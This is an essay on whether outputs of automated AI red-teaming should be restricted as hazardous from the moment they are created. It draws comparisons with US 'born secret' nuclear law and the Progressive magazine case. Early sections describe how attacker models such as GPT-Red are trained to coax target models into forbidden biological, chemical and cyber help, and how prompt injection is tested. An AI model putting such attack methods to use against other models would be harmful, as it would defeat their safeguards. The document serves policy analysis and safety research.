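# Whether AI-generated threat scenarios should be treated as hazardous from the moment of creation

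## What automated red-teaming produces and when it could count as hazardous

Automated red-teaming uses software, usually an AI model, to generate attacks or dangerous outputs in bulk so that the people responsible for a system can find its weaknesses before an adversary does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Automating this search produces a large amount of material, some of which may show how to do serious harm. A threat scenario is a generated description, design, plan or data set that shows how to do such harm.

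People disagree about whether restrictions on a threat scenario should begin as soon as it exists or only after somebody has assessed it. Supporters of early restriction worry that copies will spread before anyone has read the scenario, and that nobody will be able to recall them. Those who want assessment first worry that a blanket rule would restrict a lot of harmless text along with the few dangerous items, and keep both from the defenders who need them. The dispute is also about power, because somebody has to decide who may store, share or destroy the material.

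### How a run works

Red-teaming used to be mostly manual. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) explains that fully manual testing became impractical as the number of products grew and more things could go wrong with each. The team built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to automate part of the work. Most published red-teaming exercises and methods are now automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian et al., 2026) reviewed 228 of them, of which 190 were automated.

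The basic arrangement has three roles. An attacker model writes prompts meant to provoke a failure, a target model answers them, and a jury of other models grades the answers. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a harmless subject, the faithfulness of a model's answers. According to Microsoft, a PyRIT run starts with a data set of prompts, which converters may reword, translate or turn into another format. The tool sends the result to the target, a scoring engine reports whether the attack achieved its objective, and a database keeps the record. In longer attacks, the attacker uses the scoring engine's feedback to try again.

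The target does not have to be a chatbot, and the model under test may itself do the generating. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a test in which the company's model proposed biological designs and four automatic checks determined whether each design passed.

Automated red-teaming can easily produce attacks in large numbers. To study the wording of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues wrote 45 versions of a set of them, had a model generate 100 attack prompts from each, and ran every prompt against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. OpenAI used far more computing power to train an attacker model called GPT-Red, roughly as much as it uses for the same stage of training its production models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which the attacker earns a reward for each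 valid failure it causes, while the defending models earn theirs for resisting and finishing their original task. The attacks had a real defensive purpose and benefit. OpenAI used them to train GPT-5.6, and in a later exercise on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts.

Some of GPT-Red's training tasks required it to coax models into giving forbidden help on subjects that included biological, chemical and cyber risks. The rubric for those tasks scored each answer by how close it came to a maximally harmful one. If such a scorer works well, it ranks the answers from most to least dangerous.

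### What is left afterwards

According to the *memory data types* page of Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, by default the tool's database stores each prompt before and after conversion, each response, the score with a written rationale, the outcome of the attack and the configuration that produced it. Testers add their own material, such as experts' notes and a summary for managers or for publication.

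| What remains | What it could give an outsider |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts and instructions | A way to obtain the answer again, while the target model stays vulnerable |
| Raw outputs | The content itself, whether or not it works |
| Scores and rationales | A guide to the few outputs worth reading |
| Expert notes | Confirmation that an idea would work, or the correction it needs |
| Summaries | The general idea without the detail |
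| Code, settings, trained attacker models | The means to produce new outputs as well as the old ones |

Any ranking of these items will change over time, because a prompt loses value as developers harden their models, but a correct design stays correct. However, a team that destroys its raw outputs and keeps its prompts and settings may have destroyed very little, since the team or a thief can repeat the run. Even a grading sheet can be sensitive. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for dangerous scientific answers. Its scoring method starts by having a model write a ten-item checklist of what a workable answer must contain, which for a dangerous question is already an outline of the answer.

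Researchers who publish in this area make such distinctions case by case. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI agents for biology, is cautious, for example. It withholds the exact prompts and describes the outputs only conceptually. However, Feffer and colleagues found that the wording of instructions changed how often attacks succeeded, and they argue that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without seeing the instructions.

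### Information hazard and uplift

The usual term for the danger in such material, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The word "potential" covers a file that has never left the server, which supports the case for restriction at creation. But the definition also requires the information to be "true," which excludes a plan that would not work, and at the moment of creation usually nobody knows whether a plan would work. The definition can't settle the policy question by itself, and Bostrom did not offer it for that purpose. He expressly declines in the paper to weigh the harms of information against its benefits.

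Bostrom also distinguishes several types of information hazard, three of which fit the material from a test run fairly well. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as a blueprint, and raw outputs are the obvious place to find one. An idea hazard needs no detail, because a capable reader can work out the rest, so even a deliberately vague summary can contain one. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility, even one already in print. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search a huge range of possible ways to do harm, so a defender who identifies the worst vulnerabilities has done part of that search for the adversary. A ranked list of successful attacks is close to being an attention hazard by design.

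Uplift is the other half of the vocabulary. It means the extra help an output gives a would-be attacker beyond what that person could already obtain. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it, for a person working with a model, as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

The people without AI keep their search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people could not do the task without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny. Companies use the same comparison in their safety limits. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) gives Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological,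 radiological and nuclear weapons as "material uplift beyond what is available through public tools or research", enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

Red-teaming seldom measures how much an output would help someone cause harm. That depends on whether the output is correct, whether it is already public, and how easily someone could generate it again. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that exercises typically stop once harmful content appears, and that reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do without the model. A "harmful" label in a red-teaming log therefore usually means only that the target model produced something it should have refused to produce.

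It is hard to tell from a log whether a design is correct. In the design test described above, Reflection's model passed all four checks in 23 of 28 completed attempts, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a pass does not show that a design would succeed in a laboratory. Confirming that a doubtful design works therefore makes it more dangerous, because a reader no longer has to guess whether it does.

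Public availability lowers the hazard, though often by less than one would expect. Li and colleagues rate separately how easily a reader could find each claim in an answer and how hard it would be to assemble the scattered claims into a usable whole. An answer made entirely of public facts can still score high on the second count. Their overall formula is

S = H × R × (E + N) ÷ 8

where H is the severity of the question's subject, from 1 to 5, and R is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. E stands for how workable the answer is and N for how much it adds to public knowledge, each from 1 to 4. Because the formula adds E and N, a fully workable answer with nothing new in it gets five-eighths of the maximum for its subject, and so does a wholly new answer that would not work. Bostrom's definition would exclude the second answer altogether. The split into two parts has evidence behind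 it: when three specialists graded answers to 173 dangerous questions, their agreement (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.811 for workability and 0.768 for novelty, but only 0.568 when they gave a single overall rating of harm.

If anyone with a freely available model can produce the same text in an afternoon, securing the original offers little protection, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Feffer and colleagues ran their main experiment on freely available models, with the random settings fixed so that others could repeat it. An outsider would find it much harder to reproduce what GPT-Red finds, given what OpenAI spent on training it, so its stored outputs and the trained attacker are worth protecting.

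### Four moments at which restriction could begin

A rule could start to apply to an output when software creates it, when someone assesses it, when an authority designates it as restricted, or when its holder shares it.

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes electronic parcel lockers wants to know whether its support chatbot will tell strangers how to open a locker that isn't theirs. She runs an attacker model against the chatbot overnight. By morning the chatbot has produced 6,000 replies. The scorer has flagged 40 of them, and three of those look as if they might work.

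If restriction begins at creation, it covers all 6,000 replies, including refusals and nonsense. The engineer must then meet most of her duties before the run. She needs storage that only named people can open, and the scorer has to run inside it, because sending the replies to another company's model for grading would be a disclosure. She can't forward the three promising replies to the colleague who maintains the chatbot unless he is on the list. If the restriction is presumptive, a reviewer could later release whatever turned out to be harmless. US law already treats one subject, nuclear weapons, as "born classified", or secret from the moment the information exists.

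Under a rule that begins at assessment, the replies are ordinary company files until someone assesses them, and her main duty is to get that done. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a rule in detail for research projects at RAND, an American policy institute. Researchers would fill in one form before a project is approved, a second within eight weeks of its start and no later than its midpoint, and both again at the end. Managers and an independent body would review the answers. Projects would then be sorted into risk groups, with limits on what the riskier ones may publish. Eight weeks is a sensible interval for a research project, but a very long one when a machine writes 6,000 replies in a night.

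A good deal also turns on whether the automatic scorer counts as an assessor. If it does, the 40 flagged replies become restricted within moments of their creation, and for them the first two rules hardly differ. The other 5,960 stay open, including any dangerous ones that the scorer missed. If only a human expert counts, the delay grows. The specialists who worked for Li and colleagues needed an average of 1.47 hours per answer; at that pace one person would need four years or more of full-time work to read the engineer's whole log. (Parcel lockers are simpler than pathogens, and nobody would read every refusal with that care, but even the 40 flagged replies would take more than a week.)

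Under formal designation, the replies are unrestricted until an authorized body declares otherwise. The engineer might have to report the three replies and wait, but in the meantime she may show them to anyone. If the body then restricts them, she has to look for copies in backups, chat messages and her colleagues' laptops. An authority could avoid that search by designating a category in advance, such as every working method of opening a locker without its code. Anything in the category would be restricted from creation, but the engineer would first have to work out whether a given reply belongs there.

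A rule that begins at communication would not cover the engineer's files until she passed them on. This is close to ordinary research practice, where authors decide at publication what to leave out or release only on conditions. The Paraphrase Project, a biosecurity study led by Microsoft researchers, released its sensitive data on conditions in 2025. The engineer would need to know whether "others" includes a colleague, the contractor who maintains the lockers, or the cloud company that stores the log. She would have no duty to protect the log, so a burglar could copy the three replies from an open shared drive without her having communicated anything.

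## How US law makes nuclear weapons information secret from creation

US law on nuclear weapons is the best-known example of a restriction that begins at creation. The Atomic Energy Act calls the restricted information Restricted Data. The terms "born classified" and "born secret" come from a reading of the Act's definition of Restricted Data and do not appear in the Act. The Department of Energy, which runs the system, has since added procedures that look much like ordinary case-by-case review.

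### The definition

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it control of "restricted data". The term covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. The definition was not limited to government work. This hardly mattered in 1946, when the government had a near monopoly on the subject, but it became more important after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and kept the same structure.

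The 1954 definition is still in force. As quoted in the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), it takes in "all data concerning" three subjects:

1. the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
2. "the production of special nuclear material", which means chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy", as in a reactor.

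The only exception is for data that officials have declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of how dangerous the data are or who produced them. It can also cover theoretical work, because "design" includes related research and development data, and the Act's definition of research and development includes "theoretical analysis". Even calculations done by hand at home can fall within it. The Council remarked that neither of these supporting definitions "is readily confined".

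Most of what an engineer at a commercial power station knows is not secret, even though the third item, read literally, would cover it, because officials have spent decades removing information from the category. The Department of Energy's *Information Classification* (1997), a proposed rule with a long explanatory preamble, describes how nearly fifty years of declassification had reduced the category to a core. Five areas of nuclear technology still contained secrets: weapon design and use, the production of weapons and their materials, inertial confinement fusion (which compresses tiny fuel pellets), military reactors, and isotope separation. Officials had already released some of the information even in those areas.

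### Ordinary classification starts from the other end

Most US government secrets have a different legal basis, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Under the order, information starts out open and becomes secret only if four conditions hold. An official with the authority to classify information must decide to classify it. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must belong to one of the order's listed categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could be expected to cause.

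The National Research Council described the same difference under an earlier order. Ordinary secrecy required "an affirmative act by a government official", but the department treated Restricted Data as secret without any government involvement.

Suppose a radio enthusiast with no government connections works out a weakness in a military radio from equipment she bought second-hand. Officials could not classify her notes under the order, because the government neither owns nor controls them, though other laws might limit what she does with them. If her notes were about the design of a nuclear weapon, the Atomic Energy Act would cover them. An official who classifies information under the order also normally sets a date or event for its release, whereas Restricted Data never has one and stays secret until an authorized person declassifies it.

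### How officials decide

The Department of Energy implements the Act through Part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), separates two kinds of decision. An "initial determination" settles whether new information is Restricted Data, and ordinarily only the director of the department's Office of Classification can make one. Everyone else makes "derivative" decisions by comparing a document with a guide that reflects what senior officials have already decided. In 1995 the National Research Council counted some 880 detailed guides and about 5,000 people with authority to classify documents.

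New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director rules on it. If a classifier can't find a guide that applies, the document goes to an official in the same agency and then, if necessary, to the director. The director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information. If it does not, the director must make an initial determination and report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. In the meantime, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret, the middle of three levels. The minimum used to be Confidential, the lowest level, but the Department of Energy (2018) raised it when it rewrote the Part, reasoning that most Restricted Data is Secret.

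To classify something new, the director has to find more than a match with the definition. Its unauthorized release must also be reasonably expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director first checks that secrecy would not serve a forbidden purpose, then consults lists of subjects that are generally secret or generally open. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are on the first list, for example, and basic physics is on the second. Section 1045.70 then gives seven criteria:

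| What the director considers | Which way a "yes" points |
| --- | --- |
| Do knowledgeable people already know it, or could they easily see it? | Release |
| Would publication help others counter US weapons or otherwise put them at risk? | Secrecy |
| Would it significantly help an adversary towards a nuclear capability? | Secrecy |
| Would it help terrorists? | Secrecy |
| Would publication harm US foreign relations? | Secrecy |
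| Would publication benefit public welfare, including debate, education and economic growth? | Release |
| Would publication cut a government program's costs or make the public more willing to accept it? | Release |

The department added the question about terrorists in 2018. The criteria have no weights, so two careful directors could reach different answers. But they do make assessment part of a rule known for skipping it, and several resemble the criteria used to assess AI outputs. The third and fourth concern uplift, and the first concerns public availability.

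The director may not classify the information if the analysis leaves "significant doubt" about the need to do so. Until the director decides, though, the presumption keeps the information secret despite any doubt. This is sensible when the review has a deadline and somebody to carry it out. Without those, a presumption meant to last 90 days could last indefinitely.

Removing information from the category is harder than adding it. A different official, the director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, decides whether to declassify, using the same seven criteria. The Department of Energy's 1997 proposal likewise gave declassification to the more senior of two directors because the material was sensitive. For information mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must also agree. The Department of Energy reviews its guides at least once every five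 years, and any member of the public may propose a release.

Officials can also classify a new discovery in a field they made public long ago, unless the discovery has already spread widely in the open literature. The 1997 preamble gives the example of reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used reactor fuel. The established technology is public, but officials could still classify a major breakthrough.

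Section 1045.75 bars officials from using the nuclear categories to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not withhold information that concerns only the environment or public or worker health and safety. People with access are "encouraged and expected" to challenge secrecy they think improper, and agencies may not retaliate against them. However, the Department of Energy makes the final decision on those challenges. An interagency panel can hear appeals about ordinary secrets, but it has no jurisdiction over Restricted Data. The ban on using secrecy to avoid embarrassment therefore depends heavily on the department's own officials, even when the information could embarrass the department.

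### Leaks, comments and collections

Under section 1045.60, information stays classified after an unauthorized disclosure, although a sufficiently authoritative or credible disclosure leads the department to consider declassifying it. An official may therefore have to protect information that newspaper readers already know. Section 1045.65 helps explain the reasoning behind this. It bars people with access from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or classification status of suspected Restricted Data in public sources, and a rumour is more useful to a weapons program once an expert has confirmed it.

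One drawback of this silence is that insiders can't correct false claims in newspapers. If they routinely denied false claims, readers could soon identify the true ones by the lack of a denial.

Part 1045 also allows officials to classify information made up of unclassified parts, in two cases. In "association", two or more unclassified facts become a classified statement when somebody combines them in a specific way. Similarly, a staff list and a list of payroll numbers can together reveal who earns what. In "compilation", a large number of often similar items gain enough value from their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" to merit classification. Similarly, a burglar would value a complete, sorted list of every house in town that is empty in August, even if each entry came from a public holiday photograph.

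A trained classifier can apply either label, but needs a guide that covers the compilation to classify one. Otherwise, the director decides. Officials can mark an association paragraph by paragraph, but they may never mark a compilation that way, since no single paragraph contains the secret. The eCFR text suggests limiting the damage to openness by moving the classified material into a separate addendum so that the public can have the rest. That would work for a report with one sensitive chapter, but hardly for a compilation.

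### The amendment of July 2026 that did not happen

Part 1045 nearly got an expiry date in 2026. An April 2025 executive order had directed several agencies to add "sunset" dates to their energy regulations, so that each rule would lapse unless the agency renewed it. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on May 29, would have added section 1045.226, causing Part 1045 to expire on July 13, 2031 unless the department extended it. The department gave most of the other regulations on its list only one year, but gave five to those that protect its staff, sites, materials and information.

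The department had used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes, and promised to withdraw the rule if it drew significant objections. The rule drew such objections, including one commenter's argument that regulations could lapse even if the department never held the consultations it was promising. A note by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), reports that the department withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect. The eCFR contents list for July 13 therefore still ends at section 1045.225. An identical proposal, published on the same day as the withdrawn rule, remained pending in July.

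If Part 1045 had expired, the information would have stayed secret, because the Act defines Restricted Data and no regulation can repeal the Act. The expiry would have removed the rules in Part 1045, including the seven criteria, the rule on significant doubt and the ban on using classification to hide embarrassment. Someone who dislikes born-classified secrecy therefore has good reason to want the regulation kept.

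### Is private information born secret?

Section 1045.90 covers privately generated information, the department's term for information produced by people who are not working for the government or under a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify such information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The notice need not give any details, but it must protect both national security and the private party's interests.

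This procedure is strange for information that is supposed to be secret already. Suppose a retired physics teacher fills a notebook with her own calculations, some of which fit the statutory definition of Restricted Data. Either the notebook contains Restricted Data as soon as she writes those calculations down, and the Secretary's signature only confirms this, or it is an ordinary notebook until the Secretary signs.

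The first reading has good support. The Act's definition of Restricted Data (RD) covers "all data" on its subjects and has no exception for private work. The 1997 preamble traces the department's authority over private information to that definition, so section 1045.90 would limit who may exercise that authority rather than create it. According to the preamble, the new procedures reduce the emphasis on the born-classified concept but do not abolish it, and abolishing it would require Congress to amend the Act. An older version of the section, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), allowed the department to "classify RD which is privately generated", which suggests that the material was Restricted Data before the department made any decision.

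Part 1045 also applies to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data. Anyone who has a document that might contain Restricted Data and intends to publish it must first have the department review it. As written, that includes the teacher.

The second reading relies on what the rules require officials to do. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must determine "whether" private information is classified, which normally means the answer could be no. The nuclear part of Part 1045's definition of classified information also refers to information "determined to be" Restricted Data, which suggests that someone has to make that determination. The older version of the rules added that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary had to decide personally and in writing for private information to be classified. The current version omits the phrase about classifying "RD", but the change matters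 little because the Department of Energy described it in 2018 as rewording for clarity.

The department's description of who the rule affects also supports the second reading. In 2018 it certified that the revised rule would not burden small businesses, because the rule applied only to federal agencies and the very few private entities with access to Restricted Data. That count is hard to defend if the rule also imposes duties on every private person who thinks of something within the definition.

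The first reading is the stronger interpretation of the Act, because a department can't narrow a statute by regulation, as this one acknowledged in 1997. The second better describes how the department has bound itself to behave, and courts generally expect agencies to follow their own rules. One could reconcile the two by treating the teacher's notes as presumptively secret from creation and definitively secret on signature. But the regulation gives the director of the Office of Classification the power to end the ordinary presumption, and gives the Secretary the power over private information. It sets no deadline for the Secretary, so the teacher could wait a long time for an answer.

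The difference would matter to her mainly in that interval. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article on whether the Act could reach AI models, explains that communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to do so. A teacher who innocently shows her notebook to a friend is therefore unlikely to go to prison under either reading. However, the Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop someone who is "about to" violate it. On the first reading, the government could try this before the Secretary had signed anything. On the second, the teacher could plausibly argue that there was nothing yet to protect. The government's 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine raised this question but ended without a final answer.

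She would also have trouble finding out whether the law covered her notebook. The National Research Council noted that some volumes of the department's classification guide are classified, and a friend with a security clearance could not tell her whether her published sources were right. She could send the notebook to the department for review, but many people would hesitate because they might not get it back. A born-secret rule works much better for people inside the system, who have guides, safes and trained classifiers, than for someone who doesn't know the system exists.

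### What the government has done in practice

The only known use of the power over private information came in June 2001, when the Department of Energy announced in the Federal Register that certain privately generated information about a new uranium enrichment process was Restricted Data. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed the laser-based process, known as SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), and licensed it to the American enrichment company USEC. The decision was easy to justify because enrichment is one route to the material for a bomb, and the department's list of generally open subjects expressly excludes it.

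The SILEX case doesn't settle which reading is right. The company had been working on the process since the early 1990s, so on the first reading years of its work had been Restricted Data before any announcement. But the company dates the classification from 2001, which fits the second reading. SILEX was also unusually easy to regulate for a private party. It had a commercial partner in the United States, needed government approval to go further, and was developing technology already covered by a treaty-level agreement between the United States and Australia. Australia imposed its own controls in parallel. These conditions would not help much with someone who had no licence to lose, or with a foreign inventor whose government declined to cooperate.

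The Nth Country Experiment examined how much secrecy can achieve when the underlying science is public. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with recent doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. They worked from public literature between 1964 and 1967. When they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it to the laboratory's staff, who supplied a result. The laboratory considered their final design credible.

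Livermore classified its report on the experiment, and the version that the government later released has large deletions. The physicists had thus produced a secret from public sources, a possibility that underlies the rules on association and compilation. The experiment provides little evidence about private information, because the physicists worked for a laboratory under government contract and the government could have classified their work even under an ordinary executive order. It better shows the limits of restricting information at creation. Another capable group could still read the same books, but classification denied it a finished design and the knowledge that experts had approved it. That may be most of what such a rule can do once the science is public.

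John Aristotle Phillips is the real person most like the physics teacher. In 1976, as a Princeton undergraduate advised by the physicist Freeman Dyson, he used public sources to write a paper on the design of an atomic bomb. He wanted to show that plutonium needed better safeguards, because if an average student could design a bomb, many other people could too. The paper made him briefly famous as the "A-Bomb Kid". Nobody built the bomb, and turning a paper design into a weapon would have taken much more work.

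Accounts differ on what the government did next. According to Zhang and Henderson, it used the Atomic Energy Act to classify the work and make distributing it illegal. In another widely repeated account, the FBI took the paper and a mock-up from his room. Both could be true, but neither identifies a written order or the official who issued it, and the formal classification remains unconfirmed. If the government did classify the work, SILEX would not be the only case of it classifying private work under the Act.

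The lack of a public notice proves little, because the Department of Energy did not exist until 1977 and the procedure requiring the Secretary's signature and a notice was introduced by a 1997 rule. Zhang and Henderson write that Restricted Data is secret automatically, even if a Princeton undergraduate discovers it independently. On that view, no official had to classify Phillips's paper, so there may never have been a classification order.

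## The Progressive case and the limits of the rule in court

In 1979 the US government sued a small magazine to stop it from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had no security clearance and did not work for the government, so the case tested whether the born-secret rule could bar an outsider from publishing. A federal judge blocked the article for six months. The government then dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine printed the article unchanged.

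### A secret from encyclopedias and factory tours

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses, to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland (2005) calls himself a "nuclear weapons abolitionist" and says he first wanted the secret so that he could build a model bomb to show at his lectures.

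Morland compared drawings in two encyclopedias and used a $500 travel allowance to take the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made parts for the bomb. He also interviewed five eminent scientists, but none both knew the secret and was willing to help. His breakthrough came at Los Alamos in November 1978, when he asked a veteran of the wartime bomb project to add some detail to one of the encyclopedia drawings. The man made one remark about what was missing, and Morland guessed most of the rest.

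Describing the article as a compilation of public facts is therefore slightly generous. The Christian Science Monitor, reviewing Morland's book in 1981, credited him with "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists". According to the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace* (2008), the government went further and alleged that Morland had probably received classified information somehow.

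### From draft to injunction

Sam Day, the managing editor, sent drafts to outside readers. One of them, a graduate student, passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had for years challenged his students to work out the secret, though none had succeeded. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

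This part of the story comes from *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), by four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who had also reviewed the draft and later gave evidence against the government. Most of them thought publication would be harmless because the technical material was either wrong or easy to deduce for anyone able to use it. But they also thought Morland could make his case against secrecy with far less technical detail.

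The editors themselves sent the department a copy, which arrived on February 27, 1979, with a letter asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. Officials could not have done so without confirming whatever they left uncorrected. On March 2 they offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine replied on March 7 that it would publish unless a court promptly stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

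Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9. On March 26 he offered the two sides a last chance to settle, with help from a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge. No mediation followed, and he issued a preliminary injunction barring publication of the article until a trial (467 F. Supp. 990).

### Why the judge stopped the article

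A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication, rather than punishing it afterwards. US courts strongly presume that such an order violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court recognized a few exceptions, such as wartime reports of when troopships will sail. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

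In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) decided that Morland's article fell under the same exception to the rule against prior restraint as the sailing dates of troopships. He reasoned that a nuclear war could begin without warning, so technical information about the bomb was comparable to the movements of troops. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case, in which the documents covered events at least three years old and the government had shown little more than that publishing them would embarrass it. In *Progressive*, the government also had a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade the disclosure.

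The comparison is weak because an enemy can sink a troopship within days of reading about it, while Warren wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb required a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. The danger he identified was that the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Yet he formally found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", echoing a test that two Supreme Court justices had proposed in the Pentagon Papers case. He did not explain why possibly saving an unnamed country some time would be a certain and immediate harm.

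He seems to have bridged that gap by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe a basic right, but a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing it could result in thermonuclear war, which nobody could correct. He called this the "disparity of risk".

The argument is persuasive as a reason for a short delay, because nobody can recall a magazine once subscribers have read it. But it sets no minimum probability, so if it justified a permanent ban, it would also justify banning almost any physics textbook, which has some tiny chance of helping somebody build a bomb. The *New York Times* at first took a similar view of delay. In editorials that DeVolpi and colleagues quote, it said on March 11 that a week or two of restraint was tolerable for a monthly, but by March 25 it had turned against the government's case.

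The Act also required the government to show that the editors had "reason to believe" that the article would injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the country. Warren nevertheless found that the defendants met the "reason to believe" standard. Zhang and Henderson observe that he seems to have taken this for granted once he had found the information potentially injurious. Under that approach, the state-of-mind requirement protects almost no defendants.

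His findings contain a better basis, though he did not expressly rely on it. Officials had telephoned and visited the editors in early March to tell them what harm they expected. Such a warning gives a publisher some reason to believe that harm will follow. But if a warning is enough, the government could establish the required state of mind in any case by telephoning the publisher.

The government argued that public facts can add up to a secret, and that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Warren was sympathetic, pointing out that an author needs skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But Warren also found that the article contained concepts he could not find in the public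 literature, so his ruling did not have to rest on combination alone. The case therefore supports classification by compilation less strongly than it first appears to.

### Was it already public?

The government's most important witness was Hans Bethe, one of the best-known physicists of the century, who swore that the public literature did not contain the ideas in the article. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, swore for the defence that a competent physicist could work them out from a diagram in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. The defence's strongest witness was Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory who knew the real secret and still thought there was little left to protect.

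Kidder and Bethe argued the point privately between April and the summer of 1979, in ten letters that never reached the court. Morland (2002) made them public in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder sent Bethe several published articles, some of them about a Soviet physicist who had openly discussed a related idea with American scientists in 1976. Officials in Washington had then telephoned the laboratories to ask them to keep the talk quiet. Bethe replied that a foreign reader would have to be very astute to put two of the articles together, and that the most creative scientists do not usually read much.

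Kidder answered that a government seeking a hydrogen bomb would have a competent team search the literature systematically, perhaps by computer. He saw no chance that such a team would miss the articles or fail to understand them. Officials could not consistently call the secret vital and assume that foreign governments would search for it incompetently.

Kidder's argument was more convincing about serious weapons programs. Bethe's stronger point was about countries that had not yet decided whether to build nuclear weapons. He worried chiefly about South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not find the idea on their own, and he thought that an easy way to make a hydrogen bomb might tempt a country that would otherwise have built no nuclear weapons. Kidder had also referred him to a classified 1977 letter from Livermore's classification officer, which reported that fusion scientists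 in Germany, and probably in Japan and Canada, already knew of the idea. Bethe called that a slow leak and said Morland's article would be a blow-out.

In a last handwritten note, Bethe told Kidder that Kidder was right about two of the exhibits. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been out for years. But the letter Bethe was answering made only narrow points about those exhibits, and Bethe may have conceded only those points.

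The evidence most embarrassing to the government turned up in May, when a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 progress report on nuclear weapons on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers. Officials had declassified it by mistake. According to Morland, the government argued that the report did not reveal the secret and that a reader would need his article to make sense of it. On June 15 the judge refused to lift the injunction, ruling that an official error had not put the report in the public domain. This fits the rule that a leak does not declassify anything, but the ruling did not affect how many people had already seen the report.

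### Arguing about a secret in secret

Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to promise not to disclose what they learned. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what the argument was about. On March 21 the lawyers filed a secret brief listing, "as near as we can tell", the three concepts the government wanted to suppress. The Department of Energy's head of classification agreed the next day that there were three, but he changed the list. Morland first read about the three concepts in September, after the government had dropped the case.

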